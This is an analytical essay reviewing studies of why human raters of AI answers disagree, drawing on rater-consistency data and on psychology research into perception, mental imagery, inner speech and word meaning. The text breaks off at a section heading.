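Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask whether many ratings express a preference at all. They draw on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to the same political questions often bore little relation to their earlier answers. Survey researchers call answers with no opinion behind them non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish these from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind.

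The researchers looked for people who had scored similar material more than once in two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. Software picked out pairs of similar prompts scored by the same person. A pair counted as inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (20%), as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). For the median rater, the share of inconsistent pairs was 56% in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

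These figures overstate how often people contradicted themselves, because many of the pairs weren't repeats. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical answers. In the other 70, a person gave different scores to different answers.

An appendix meant to show that the result is robust makes this problem more visible. At the same similarity threshold, it lists 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM, of which 55% are inconsistent, but the main text reports 683 pairs and 20%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The appendix rate stays between 54% and 55% whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical. If people were giving unstable scores to nearly the same material, one would expect the gaps between scores to shrink as the match became closer. Many of the gaps more likely come from differences between the answers.

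PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts. Its 673 observations come from seven pairs of similar prompts, and the researchers judged that one prompt was more harmful than the other in four of these pairs. By the appendix's definitions, about 106 of the 240 inconsistencies were cases in which a rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought a rater should.

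The other three pairs are a better test because the researchers considered the two prompts in each pair equivalent. The two scores differed by 15 points or less in 71% of observations on these pairs, and by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron while suppressing automatic shutdown.

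Laypeople may not take those two prompts to mean the same thing. The average score was 80 for the request to ignore alarms and 65 for the request to maximise power, so raters as a group found one more worrying than the other. Some may have pictured sabotage in one case and an engineer seeking efficiency in the other. That would be a difference in comprehension, which could well be stable. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that independent validation would strengthen the result.

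### The 44 identical repeats

The strictest comparison in PRISM covers 44 cases in which the same person scored the same answer to the same prompt from the same model. The two scores differed by 35 points on average, and by as much as 90. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases into four groups:

- They called 25 cases (57%) non-attitudes. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as 10, 50 and 100.
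- They called 14 (32%) constructed preferences. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as either balanced or evasive.
- They put 4 (9%) down to measurement problems. A chatbot had merely repeated the user's prompt, and the same rater gave this failure scores of 47 and 1.
- They regarded one case (2%) as a real but unsettled opinion, about whether an AI should agree with a political statement.

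These cases all had a gap of at least 15 points because the researchers selected for it. The paper doesn't report how many other identical repeats received similar scores, so readers can't calculate a retest correlation or tell how common non-attitudes are. The selection steps also don't require the two ratings to come from different days, so two copies of a reply scored minutes apart would count.

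The classification relies on the researchers' judgment of what a person could plausibly care about. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings and other generic exchanges as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference anyone might hold about a greeting. The type of content was one of their criteria, so this pattern largely follows from how they classified the cases. Even so, no lasting trait explains why one person would rate the same greeting 10, 50 and 100, so all of that variation belongs in the occasion part.

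### Are inconsistent raters more permissive?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that less consistent raters tended to give lower harm scores. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Across raters, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65.

"Inconsistency" has a different meaning here. The researchers grouped the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, then divided the variance of each person's scores within a theme by the variance expected in random sets of that person's scores. A low ratio counts as consistent. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, and a rater who notices the differences will have a higher ratio than one who doesn't.

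The scale's upper limit could produce the link between consistency and harsh ratings. Suppose two people score five prompts about self-harm. A strict rater gives 90, 95, 100, 100 and 100, while a lenient one gives 40, 55, 70, 85 and 100. Both also score five harmless prompts at 0. The strict rater's ratio is below 0.01 and the lenient rater's is about a third. Each might give the same scores next week, but the strict rater looks far more consistent because the scale leaves little room between "very harmful" and "worst possible".

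Dividing by each person's own variance corrects for raters who bunch all their scores together, but not for this ceiling, because the scores of 0 keep the strict rater's overall variance high. The appendices report no check for the ceiling's effect, such as leaving out the themes where scores cluster near 100. The 13-point gap may still reflect a real difference in steadiness, but these data can't confirm it.

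The researchers report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In a simulation described in the appendix, they repeatedly drew five raters and checked whether most scored a prompt above 50. Compared with all raters together, the verdict flipped for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half and for 11 when they used the less consistent half. Some close votes will change whichever raters are left out, so consistency probably accounts for only part of the 17. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 would be about 11%. Adding the two counts gives nearly 19%, but the appendix doesn't explain how the researchers calculated 18.6%.

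They also tested whether personal characteristics predict the inconsistency ratio. For 97 raters, they entered race, gender, age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use, experience of toxic content and three psychological factors into one model. None had a clear effect. After allowing for these characteristics, the ratio varied more than four times as much between themes as between raters. This suggests that the ratio mostly reflects the topic, and that screening raters by background wouldn't remove the inconsistency. Traits may still affect the harm ratings themselves, which PluriHarms analyses separately.

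Retesting a small share of items would give much better evidence. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project.

But they also point out that a retest can't detect a rater who consistently interprets a question in an unusual way. If two raters take "helpful" to mean different things, the question lacks measurement invariance, meaning that it doesn't measure the same thing in everyone who answers it. Both raters could pass every consistency test, and a developer would easily mistake their stable disagreement for a difference in values.

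### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues looked for causes of disagreement in the answers. They used two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of AI answers. MultiPref raters chose between the answers, and HelpSteer2 raters scored each one from 1 to 5. Raters had diverging preferences on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers read a sample of 50 such pairs from each dataset and assigned causes, with moderate agreement. A pair could have more than one cause, so the percentages for the causes add up to more than 100.

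| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors and made-up facts | 14% | 24% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
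| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections" rather than rater mistakes. The table supports a narrower claim, that the answers usually differed in some way that people could reasonably disagree about. The researchers inferred the causes from the answers themselves, so some disagreements could still have come from one rater's mistake.

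Several of the causes of disagreement could involve either raters' values or their thinking. One person asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and received one answer of 356 words and another of 53. A rater might choose the short answer because they consider brevity courteous, or because they lost track of the long answer's main point among its headings. When an answer contains an error, raters may disagree about how much it matters, or one of them may not have noticed it. Zhang and colleagues mention both possibilities, and the votes don't show which occurred.

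### Predicting a rater from past ratings

Researchers can also test for stable differences by training a model on a person's ratings of some texts and using it to predict that person's ratings of others. The model can succeed only if the person's ratings follow some pattern across texts.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained language models on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. Four of the five tasks concerned tweets, Reddit comments or emails, and the fifth the safety of conversations with AI. The models' predictions improved a little when they were given a rater's age, gender, race and education. They improved much more when each rater had an arbitrary ID number, which let the models learn that person's habits. Adding the demographic details to the ID made no substantial difference.

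Demographics didn't help with raters who weren't in the training data. The small gain for familiar raters came mainly from those with a unique combination of attributes, which the model could use like an ID. The researchers concluded that the model had learned little about how background relates to judgment.

A rater's ID can reveal a lasting reaction to particular kinds of text, or just general severity. A model that learns that rater 72 finds everything slightly rude will predict that rater's scores better, but this knowledge would not help it predict which of two answers the rater prefers.

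Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, tried to put such habits into words. A language model read some of a person's ratings and wrote a short description of the values that might explain them. A second model used this "value profile" to predict the person's other ratings. The researchers compared the profiles with demographic details and with the raw past ratings.

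Past ratings were the best predictor on the four large datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgments. The profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in those ratings. They also predicted better than demographics wherever the researchers could compare the two, except on the survey of US political opinions, where party affiliation was a strong predictor. The comparison on people's preferences between chatbot replies used only about 8,000 ratings from PRISM, and its results were noisy.

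For the toxicity ratings, sorting raters into two groups by profile kept 60% of the useful information about them, and eight groups did about as well as a separate profile for each rater. Lasting differences between raters may therefore be fairly simple in some tasks. Grouping worked less well on the hate speech and moral judgment data.

The researchers call these descriptions values, but they inferred them from the ratings alone. Any stable habit of reading or reasoning would end up in the profile too. The rater in the headache example reads for the gist and misses the warning about a stiff neck. A language model given her votes on twenty medical answers might write that she values brevity and reassurance. That description would predict her next vote well, but it would be wrong about her values if she would have chosen the longer answers after noticing their warnings.

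A profile based on a separate questionnaire about values would avoid this problem, and Sorensen and colleagues mention direct elicitation as an option. If past ratings still predicted much better than such a profile, the difference would include both habits that aren't values and values the questionnaire missed.

### Stable ways of explaining a judgment

Written explanations contain more information than votes. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied two datasets in which the same four people labelled every item and explained each label. They removed as much of the item's content as they could, then trained a classifier to recognise who had written an explanation.

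On the entailment dataset, the best classifier identified the writer of a single explanation 56.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it received the average of 50 explanations by the same person, it was right 96.4% of the time. Most of what a person writes about an item depends on the item, and the personal pattern becomes clear only over many explanations.

The result shows that people have recognisable habits when they explain their labels, but some of these are writing habits. The four people differed in the length of their explanations and in how often they used negations, quotations and words like "might". The classifier also had access to the labels, which the four people used in different proportions. Someone who writes long, cautious explanations may reason differently from someone who writes short ones, or may only write differently.

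Consistency across 50 items also does not show that a habit lasts. Chen et al. compared explanations of different items, while Orlikowski et al. and Sorensen et al. compared ratings of different texts. None of these comparisons required the same person to judge the same item again on another day, so a mood or a reading of the instructions that lasted through one session could look like a personal trait. Even stable explanations may not reveal the true reasons for a choice, since people in choice-blindness experiments have sincerely explained choices they never made.

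## Laboratory evidence that people perceive, imagine and define things differently

Repeated ratings can show that two raters persistently disagree, but not what either of them saw or understood. Psychologists have studied these differences more directly by asking people what colours they see in a photograph, whether they can picture a sunrise, and whether a finch is more like a penguin or a whale. The participants weren't rating AI answers, so linking each finding to a rater's choice requires a further argument.

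### The dress

In 2015 people on the internet argued about the color of a dress in a photograph. The dress was blue and black, but many people saw it as white and gold.

The leading explanation is that viewers make different assumptions about the lighting. The light reaching the eye from a piece of cloth depends on the colours of the cloth and of the light falling on it, and the visual system has to separate the two. The photograph gives few clues about the lighting. Viewers who assume that the dress is in shadow, where the light is bluish, discount the blue and see white and gold. Viewers who assume warm artificial light discount the yellow and see blue and black. Lafer-Sousa, Hermann and Conway (2015) suggest that people who assume neutral light see blue and brown.

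Wallisch (2017), in *Illumination assumptions account for individual differences in the perceptual interpretation*, tested this explanation by surveying about 13,000 people. According to BuzzFeed News' *The Color You See "The Dress" Might Depend On When You Wake Up*, 8,084 of them responded a month after the photograph appeared and 5,333 a year later. People who assumed the dress was in shadow were much more likely to see white and gold, Wallisch writes in Slate's *Two Years Later, We Finally Know Why People Saw "The Dress" Differently* (2017). Earlier studies had found the same link. However, these people had already seen the colours when they described the lighting. Some may have seen white cloth and concluded that it must be in shadow, so we can't tell from the surveys whether the assumption or the colour came first.

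It is less clear why people would assume different lighting. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues found that women and older people were more likely to see white and gold. They suggest that people who are most active in daylight come to expect bluish light, while night owls expect the warmer light of lamps. They also say that people may have similar expectations about light but differ over other aspects of the scene. Genes seem to play a small part. BuzzFeed News reports that the testing company 23andMe polled about 25,000 customers and found no genes that predicted what they saw. Identical twins saw the same colours more often than fraternal twins did, but not always.

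Jonauskaite et al. (2018) note that people looking at the same monitor still disagree about its colours, and that most continue to see the same colours over time, though some switch. Most of this disagreement would therefore persist if the same people were tested again.

The dress is a good example of a cognitive difference, because people who want the same thing can still disagree about it. If a user asks an image generator for a white and gold dress in the shade, two raters who both want to match the request could choose different pictures because they see different colours. This is much less likely with text, since readers seldom disagree about which letters are on the screen. They may skip a line or misunderstand it, but those are differences in attention and comprehension. Even among images, the dress is an extreme case. It became famous because it divided people, and most photographs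 give better clues about the lighting.

The way people fill in missing information may be a closer parallel. Witzel, Racey and O'Regan (2017), in *The most reasonable explanation of "the dress"*, argue that viewers don't realise how much their judgments depend on assumptions about lighting, and so are surprised when others see different colours. A rater may be just as unaware of filling in a missing fact, such as who is asking about the headache. If some raters habitually picture patients and others picture professionals, their disagreement comes from both the unclear request and a lasting difference in how they complete it. This is only an analogy, since an experiment on colour vision can't show how people read requests.

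### Shared and private taste

Other experiments examine which images people like. Psychologists divide judgments of attractiveness into shared taste, which corresponds to the item part of a rating, and private taste, which corresponds to the rater-by-item part. In three experiments published in 2006, Johannes Hönekopp had people judge the same faces twice and found that private taste mattered about as much as shared taste. In 2018, Edward Vessel and colleagues reported that people's tastes overlap more for faces and landscapes than for buildings and works of art.

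Raters who compare AI-generated pictures may therefore have many stable disagreements, especially about artistic pictures. But this isn't evidence of cognitive differences, because two people can notice all the same things in a painting and still like it to different degrees, which is a value difference under the working test. The results also can't show how much taste varies for prose or medical advice, where raters judge accuracy and usefulness as well as appeal.

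### Galton's breakfast table

In 1880 Francis Galton published a survey in which he asked people to picture their breakfast table that morning and describe how bright, well defined and colourful the image was. Phillips (2025), in *Aphantasia reimagined*, recounts Galton's astonishment when most of the men of science he questioned said they knew nothing of mental imagery. Yet people without it could give lifelike descriptions of what they had seen, and some were accomplished painters.

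Aphantasia is the absence or near-absence of voluntary mental imagery. Researchers usually diagnose it with the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire, which asks people to picture scenes such as a rising sun and rate 16 details from 1 ("no image at all") to 5 ("as vivid as normal vision"). Totals run from 16 to 80. Researchers have used cutoffs of 23, 25 or 32 in different studies, and someone could score 32 by reporting fairly clear images for some details and none for others.

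Estimates of how common aphantasia is depend on the cutoff researchers use. Phillips puts it at 1–4% of people. Monzel, Digard and Zeman (2026), in *The diversity of consciousness*, put it at 3–5%, but cite 0.7% for people with no visual imagery at all.

Monzel and colleagues point out that two people with equally good imagery may honestly give it different scores on the questionnaire, since neither can experience the other's imagery for comparison. A question about which answer is more helpful has the same weakness. Monzel and colleagues make an exception for people with no imagery, who can reliably report its absence. Vividness also changes from one attempt to the next in the same person, so a single score includes some occasion noise.

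### Why people without imagery pass imagery tests

People without mental images mostly do as well as others on problems that seem to need them. Phillips describes a 2022 study by Pounder and colleagues, who compared people scoring 25 or less on the questionnaire with people scoring 35 or more. In one task, participants decided whether two drawings showed the same solid shape from different angles. In another, they watched boxes change colour and then tapped them in the same order. In a third, they worked out in their heads how many moves it would take to rearrange some coloured balls. The two groups were about equally accurate on all three tasks, though people with aphantasia were slower on the harder ball problems.

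Knight and colleagues (2022) designed a memory task to prevent people from using words in place of images. Participants saw a striped patch for a quarter of a second, followed by a pattern that masked it, and reported the angle of the stripes nine seconds later. On half the trials they also had to memorise a sequence of dots during the wait. People with the lowest possible imagery score did as well as everyone else. Weber and colleagues (2024) got the same result with a very similar task.

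Other tests do find differences, including some in bodily responses that people can't easily fake:

- Most people's pupils shrink when they imagine something bright. Those of people with aphantasia don't.
- Most people sweat slightly when they read a frightening story. People with aphantasia hardly do, although they react to frightening pictures.
- When researchers show a different pattern to each eye, people see one pattern at a time. Most people are more likely to see a pattern first if they have just imagined it, but people with aphantasia are not.

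An adequate account has to explain both the normal performance and the missing responses. Phillips considers four rivals before offering his own.

| Account | What would be happening | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Different reporting | People have similar imagery but describe it differently | Many people who deny seeing images readily report imagined sounds, so they seem to understand the question |
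| Faulty introspection | The images are there, but people fail to notice them | The bodily responses to imagery are missing too |
| Unconscious imagery | Images guide performance without being experienced | It gives no reason for the missing bodily responses |
| Other strategies | There are no images, and people use words or facts instead | People did well on the striped-patch task, which was designed to prevent this |

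One memory study offers some direct evidence for other strategies. People with aphantasia were less likely to say they had tried to picture the stripes. They also lacked the usual advantage for vertical and horizontal stripes, which suggests that they remembered a label such as "two o'clock". But Weber and colleagues could decode the remembered angle from activity in the brain's visual areas equally well in both groups, which wouldn't be expected if people with aphantasia had used a purely verbal strategy.

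Phillips separates visual-object imagery, such as the colour and brightness of a sunset, from spatial imagery, such as where things are and how they turn. He rejects the idea that imagery varies along a single scale of vividness. Building on a 2019 proposal by Blazhenkova and Pechenkova, he argues that most people diagnosed with aphantasia lack object imagery but have spatial imagery. Spatial imagery would be enough to rotate a shape or remember an angle, but it wouldn't make anyone's pupils shrink, and people wouldn't report it on a questionnaire about vivid scenes.

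Questionnaires that ask about object and spatial imagery separately support this view. On these, people with aphantasia score far below others on object imagery and at least as high on spatial imagery. In an online study that asked people to compare things from memory, those with aphantasia were about as accurate as others but slower on every topic except spatial relations. Phillips's account fits the evidence best of the five, partly because he defines "spatial imagery" very broadly, to include abstract layouts, imagined touch and imagined movement. He accepts that researchers have yet to establish which of these forms people use.

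These results give reason not to assume that an unusual inner experience leads to unusual choices. If people can rotate shapes equally well with or without vivid mental pictures, they may also judge most AI answers alike. The most likely exceptions are answers that affect readers emotionally. Monzel and colleagues report that the weaker sweat response to frightening text also appeared with material meant to arouse sympathy. A rater who feels little on reading a ghost story, or a graphic description of meningitis, might value it differently from one who is moved by it. This is a guess, and the direction of any difference is unclear, since a frightened rater could find a medical warning either more useful or more upsetting.

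Aphantasia is also too rare to have much effect on pooled votes. If 4% of raters had it and all of them switched sides, a 60–40 vote could fall to 56–44, and the fitted score gap would drop from 0.41 to 0.24. The winner could change only if its share was 54% or less. Differences among people with ordinary imagery would involve many more raters, but the evidence there is weaker. Monzel and colleagues report that vividness ratings predict which of two competing patterns a person sees first only when the sample includes people without imagery.

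### Inner speech

Many people experience some of their thinking as a voice in their head. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) studied whether people who report little of this inner speech perform differently. They recruited 47 people with high scores for inner speech and 46 with low scores from 1,037 who had already filled in a questionnaire. Each person completed four tasks.

In the first task, participants saw five words one at a time and typed them from memory in order. With unrelated words, the high group put 4.2 of the five in the right place on average, and the low group 3.7. In the second task, they saw two pictures and judged whether the names of the objects rhymed. The high group was right on 92% of rhymes with matching spelling, such as "bone" and "cone", compared with 84% for the low group. For rhymes with different spelling, such as "drawer" and "door", the high group was right on 84%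 and the low group on 78%.

The low group did as well as the high group on the other two tasks, switching between addition and subtraction and telling apart silhouettes of cats and dogs. Low scorers who said they had talked aloud during the memory and rhyming tasks also did about as well as high scorers. Speech seems to help with memory and rhyming whether it is silent or aloud, and people with little inner speech can often use another strategy.

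Nedergaard and Lupyan call their work the first systematic study of whether differences in inner speech affect behaviour. They didn't preregister their analysis plan, and they advise caution about results that depend on comparing subgroups, such as the effect of talking aloud. They proposed the name "anendophasia" for a lack of inner speech. Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, calls the study an original contribution but finds no compelling evidence that anyone lacks inner speech completely. Nedergaard and Lupyan acknowledge that many people in their low group reported some inner speech. This dispute matters little for raters, because differences in the amount of inner speech could still affect their judgments.

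The findings would apply most directly to verse. If a user asks for a limerick, a rater who doesn't hear the words in their head may miss a rhyme that works only in sound, or accept a pair like "cough" and "dough" that matches only on the page. The effect could be smaller than in the experiment, where people had to think of the pictures' names themselves. Memory for words could also matter when a rater compares two long answers, although the rater can usually scroll back to the first one, while the participants' words disappeared from the screen.

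None of these studies of imagery or inner speech links either trait to preference labels. Their participants rotated shapes, remembered stripes and judged rhymes rather than choosing between AI answers, so the effects on ghost stories and limericks are untested predictions.

### Is a finch more like a penguin or a whale?

Differences in word meaning could affect far more ratings, because raters receive their instructions in words. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) investigated how many versions of a common concept exist in the population.

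In their first experiment, 1,799 people in the US answered questions about either ten animals or ten politicians. Each person saw one target, such as "finch", and 36 pairs of other animals, and chose which animal in each pair was more similar to the target. Every question appeared twice so the researchers could measure consistency. People also guessed how many others out of 100 would give the same answer.

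Marti and colleagues then grouped people who answered alike, using a statistical method that doesn't fix the number of groups in advance. It favours fewer groups, but adds another when this makes people's answers much easier to predict. People repeated their first answer 88% of the time, so the method allows for some inconsistency, and two people whose answers differ only occasionally can belong to the same group.

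Marti and colleagues estimated how many versions exist beyond the sample with a refined version of a formula that ecologists use to count species. If many species turn up only once in a sample, others have probably been missed. Suppose a sample contains ten groups, of which four have one member and two have two members. The basic formula adds about 4² / (2 × 2) = 4 unseen groups, for a total of 14.

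With about 100 people per word, they found between 5 and 13 groups for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician. Estimates for the whole population went up to about 50. The paper's headline figure is at least ten to thirty variants of even common nouns, but the sample counts for several animals were below ten, so ten is not a firm minimum for every word.

In the second experiment, 16 people listed adjectives for the animals and politicians, and another 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions based on these lists, such as "Is a finch smart?" The results were similar, with 6 to 11 groups for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues note that those who disagreed may have different ideas of "graceful" rather than of seals.

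### How far to trust the count

The number of groups is the least reliable part of these results. Marti and colleagues didn't exclude any participants, and their method assumed that everyone was equally consistent. A careless person whose answers matched nobody else's could therefore become a group of one, which would raise the species formula's estimate of the number of unseen concepts.

A better measure is the chance that two random people belong to the same group, which depends mainly on the largest groups. This chance ranged from 14% to 70% for animals and from 13% to 33% for politicians. For most of these words, two people are more likely than not to differ measurably.

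The 88% consistency figure may also overstate how stable people's answers are, because both answers came from the same session. When Abercrombie and colleagues retested people after two weeks, self-agreement on labelling tasks was only 74%. If answers about finches changed as much over two weeks, some of the groups would reflect how people approached the task that day.

The figure Marti and colleagues report for agreement between different people can't be simple agreement. It averaged 50% and ranged from 33% to 62%, and they conclude that two random people were as likely to disagree as to agree. But when a question has two options, two random people agree about half the time even if opinion is evenly split, and more often otherwise (58% of the time with a 70–30 split). An average of 33% is therefore too low, and the figure can't be combined with the 88% to calculate how much of the disagreement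 was stable.

Despite these problems, two quite different tasks each showed several groups for every word. This supports the modest conclusion that people differ systematically in how they think about common things, but it doesn't show which differences in knowledge or experience are responsible.

### Unclear faces and different ideas of "happy"

People may also apply a word differently because the thing they are judging is a borderline case. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, tried to separate this cause from differences in the concept itself. They asked 253 people to adjust cartoon faces, one feature at a time, passing each face from person to person. Some tried to make the faces as happy as possible, others as sad or as ambiguous as possible. Another 684 people then rated how well words such as "happy" and "sad" described the resulting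 faces.

As expected, people disagreed most about whether the ambiguous faces showed a positive or negative emotion. But their ratings of how happy a face looked varied more for the faces designed to look happy than for the ambiguous ones. They agreed more on words that clearly didn't fit, such as "sad" for a happy face.

Liu, Marjieh and colleagues conclude that people not only have trouble with borderline cases but also have different concepts of happiness. Their design can't fully support this, because each person rated a given face only once. Some of the variation in ratings of happy faces could come from people who would rate the same face differently on another occasion.

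### From "finch" to "helpful"

Participants in these experiments did not define "helpful" or "harmful", so applying the results to raters is an inference. There are reasons to expect the meanings of these words to vary at least as much. Both are evaluative adjectives, like "graceful", which divided people far more than "feathered" did. Both are also abstract, and a 2021 study by Wang and Bi, cited by Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, found that people differ more over the meanings of abstract words. If people agree most easily about what a word excludes, raters should easily agree that an insult is unhelpful. They may still disagree about which of two competent answers is more helpful, and a developer improving a good model will have many such pairs.

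However, participants in these experiments received almost no guidance, while raters work from long instructions. A good definition, with examples, should bring their interpretations closer together. These experiments don't measure how much variation remains after rater training.

The remaining variation would breach measurement invariance. A question satisfies this condition if raters with the same underlying preference have the same chance of giving each answer, whoever they are:

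P(vote | preference, rater) = P(vote | preference)

Suppose 100 raters have read both of the earlier headache answers: A, which is short, and B, which is long and mentions the emergency signs. All 100 would want a friend with a headache to receive B. The developer asks which answer is more helpful. Sixty raters take "helpful" to mean "answers the question directly" and vote for A, while the other 40 take it to mean "prepares the reader for what might happen" and vote for B. The reward model learns a gap of 0.41 in favour of A, although no rater wants the AI to give that answer.

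A retest would not reveal this problem, but asking "Which answer would you want a friend to receive?" would, since all 100 would choose B. If the vote stayed at 60–40 after the rewording, a difference in values would be a better explanation.

The word "harmful" could cause similar trouble. One rater may call an answer harmful if it could help someone do damage, and another only if it makes damage more likely than a web search would. They might agree completely about what an AI should refuse to say, yet give the same answer very different harm scores. A developer could check for this by adapting the yes-or-no task, with questions such as "Is an answer harmful if the same information is in any library?" The developer would then know whether raters apply the word in the same way before interpreting their scores.

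### The typical mind fallacy

The blog post *Generalizing From One Example* suggests that people overlook such large differences because they tend to assume that other people's minds work like their own. It credits this explanation to the author's former professor, David Berman, who called the tendency the "typical mind fallacy." In the post's account of Galton's survey, people with mental images had assumed that everyone had them, while people without them had assumed that "seeing it in my mind" was a figure of speech. Each group could explain away what the other said, so neither learned from the disagreement that their experiences differed.

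Experiments have found that people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. In the study by Marti and colleagues, people typically guessed that about two-thirds of others would agree with them, whether the true figure was close to zero or as high as 80%. Their guesses rose only for answers that nearly everyone shared. *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings*, an earlier study, found the same overestimate among 104 people who answered questions about the definitions of everyday words.

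Nedergaard and Lupyan found that people with more inner speech gave higher estimates of how many people talk to themselves silently, but not of how many see vivid mental pictures. They projected only their own kind of experience onto others. Lupyan told Scientific American that people are surprised to learn of the variation "because they'd assumed everyone is like them".

Some projection is reasonable, since a person's own mind is the only one they can observe directly and is some evidence of what others are like, but it is a mistake to give that single example too much weight. People can also overestimate how common a difference is once they have heard about it. Phillips cites a survey in which students estimated that about a third of the population has aphantasia, many times the real figure.

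The same tendency could affect everyone involved in preference training. A developer may leave "helpful" undefined because its meaning seems obvious, and a rater who reads the word in an unusual way has no reason to mention it. Researchers who study the votes could overlook preferences they can't imagine having. Ghafouri and colleagues may well have been right to class ratings of greetings as non-attitudes, but a researcher's inability to imagine a preference is weak evidence that nobody has one.

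Asking raters how many others would agree with them is unlikely to solve the problem. In experiments by Marti and colleagues, participants' guesses rose with actual agreement only when agreement was high. A developer who relied on such guesses would learn which questions were easy but get almost no warning about those that divided people.

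## Studies that compare measured traits with people's judgments

A difference in imagery or word meaning matters for preference training only if it changes what raters choose. Researchers can check this by measuring both a trait and judgments in the same people. Several teams have done so, but most studied judgments of harm, offence, accuracy or emotion rather than choices between two AI answers.

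### Three measures of thinking style

The cognitive reflection test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005, consists of three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. The test measures performance, so people can't raise their score by describing themselves as careful thinkers. But it also measures arithmetic, and many regular survey takers have seen the puzzles before.

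The other two measures are questionnaires about cognitive style, a person's habitual way of thinking. The need for cognition scale, by John Cacioppo and Richard Petty, measures how much people enjoy effortful thought. One of its statements is "I would prefer complex to simple problems". Scales of need for cognitive closure measure how much people want a definite answer, with statements such as "I dislike questions which could be answered in many different ways".

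Both questionnaires rely on self-report. People can enjoy hard problems and still be bad at them, and scores on the need for cognition scale correlate only modestly with scores on the reflection test. The closure scale also comes close to measuring a value. A rater who dislikes open questions may process them differently, but may also want AI systems to give definite answers.

### Thinking style and moral judgment

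Psychologists began comparing thinking style with moral judgment before they compared it with judgments of AI. They often use dilemmas in which a person can save several people by killing one. Approving of the killing is called the utilitarian answer because the killing gives the best total outcome.

In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012), Paxton, Ungar and Greene had some participants take the reflection test before reading such dilemmas and others take it afterwards. Those who took it first gave more utilitarian answers, and people who scored higher on the test also tended to give more of them. In a second experiment, participants read either a strong or a weak argument defending consensual incest between adult siblings. The strong argument was more persuasive, but only when participants had extra time to think.

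Amit and Greene (2012), in *You See, the Ends Don't Justify the Means*, used two memory tasks, one with shapes and one with words, to identify people who were relatively better at visual thinking. These people were more likely to reject killing one person to save others. Participants rejected it less often when given a distracting visual task, which suggests that imagery helps cause the rejection. In a third experiment, people pictured the victim more vividly than the people who would be saved, which may explain the effect.

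Later studies partly support the link with reflection. Royzman, Landy and Leeman reported in 2015 that people who scored well on the test mostly saw the killing as permissible but not required. They found no link with the strict utilitarian view that one ought to do it. In 2021, Patil and colleagues reported eight studies in which people who reasoned better tended to give more utilitarian answers. The imagery result has less support because it comes from three experiments by one team.

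Byrd and Conway (2019) note in *Not All Who Ponder Count Costs* that earlier findings don't always replicate. They also point out that the usual dilemmas set concern for outcomes against aversion to harm, so a single answer can't measure both. They therefore added dilemmas in which the harm does little good. Suppose someone rejects the harm in 90% of those dilemmas and in 50% of the dilemmas where it saves many people. That person's concern for outcomes is the difference, 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Their aversion to harm is the rate at which they reject harm when outcomes don't decide their answer, 0.5 / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.83.

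When Byrd and Conway measured concern for outcomes and aversion to harm separately, scores on the reflection test's arithmetic puzzles predicted only concern for outcomes, while scores on logic problems predicted both. "Reflective" people therefore don't share a single moral outlook, and the result depends on the kind of reflection measured.

These studies make it harder to separate cognitive differences from value differences. In a dilemma, everyone reads the same facts, and two people may still disagree after fully explaining themselves. Under the working test, this counts as a value difference, yet reasoning style partly predicts people's judgments, and blocking their visual imagery can shift them. The earlier headache example involves a similar trade-off between frightening many healthy readers and saving a few ill ones. A rater might sincerely value the warning more because they vividly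 picture the one patient with meningitis.

### Need for closure and false answers

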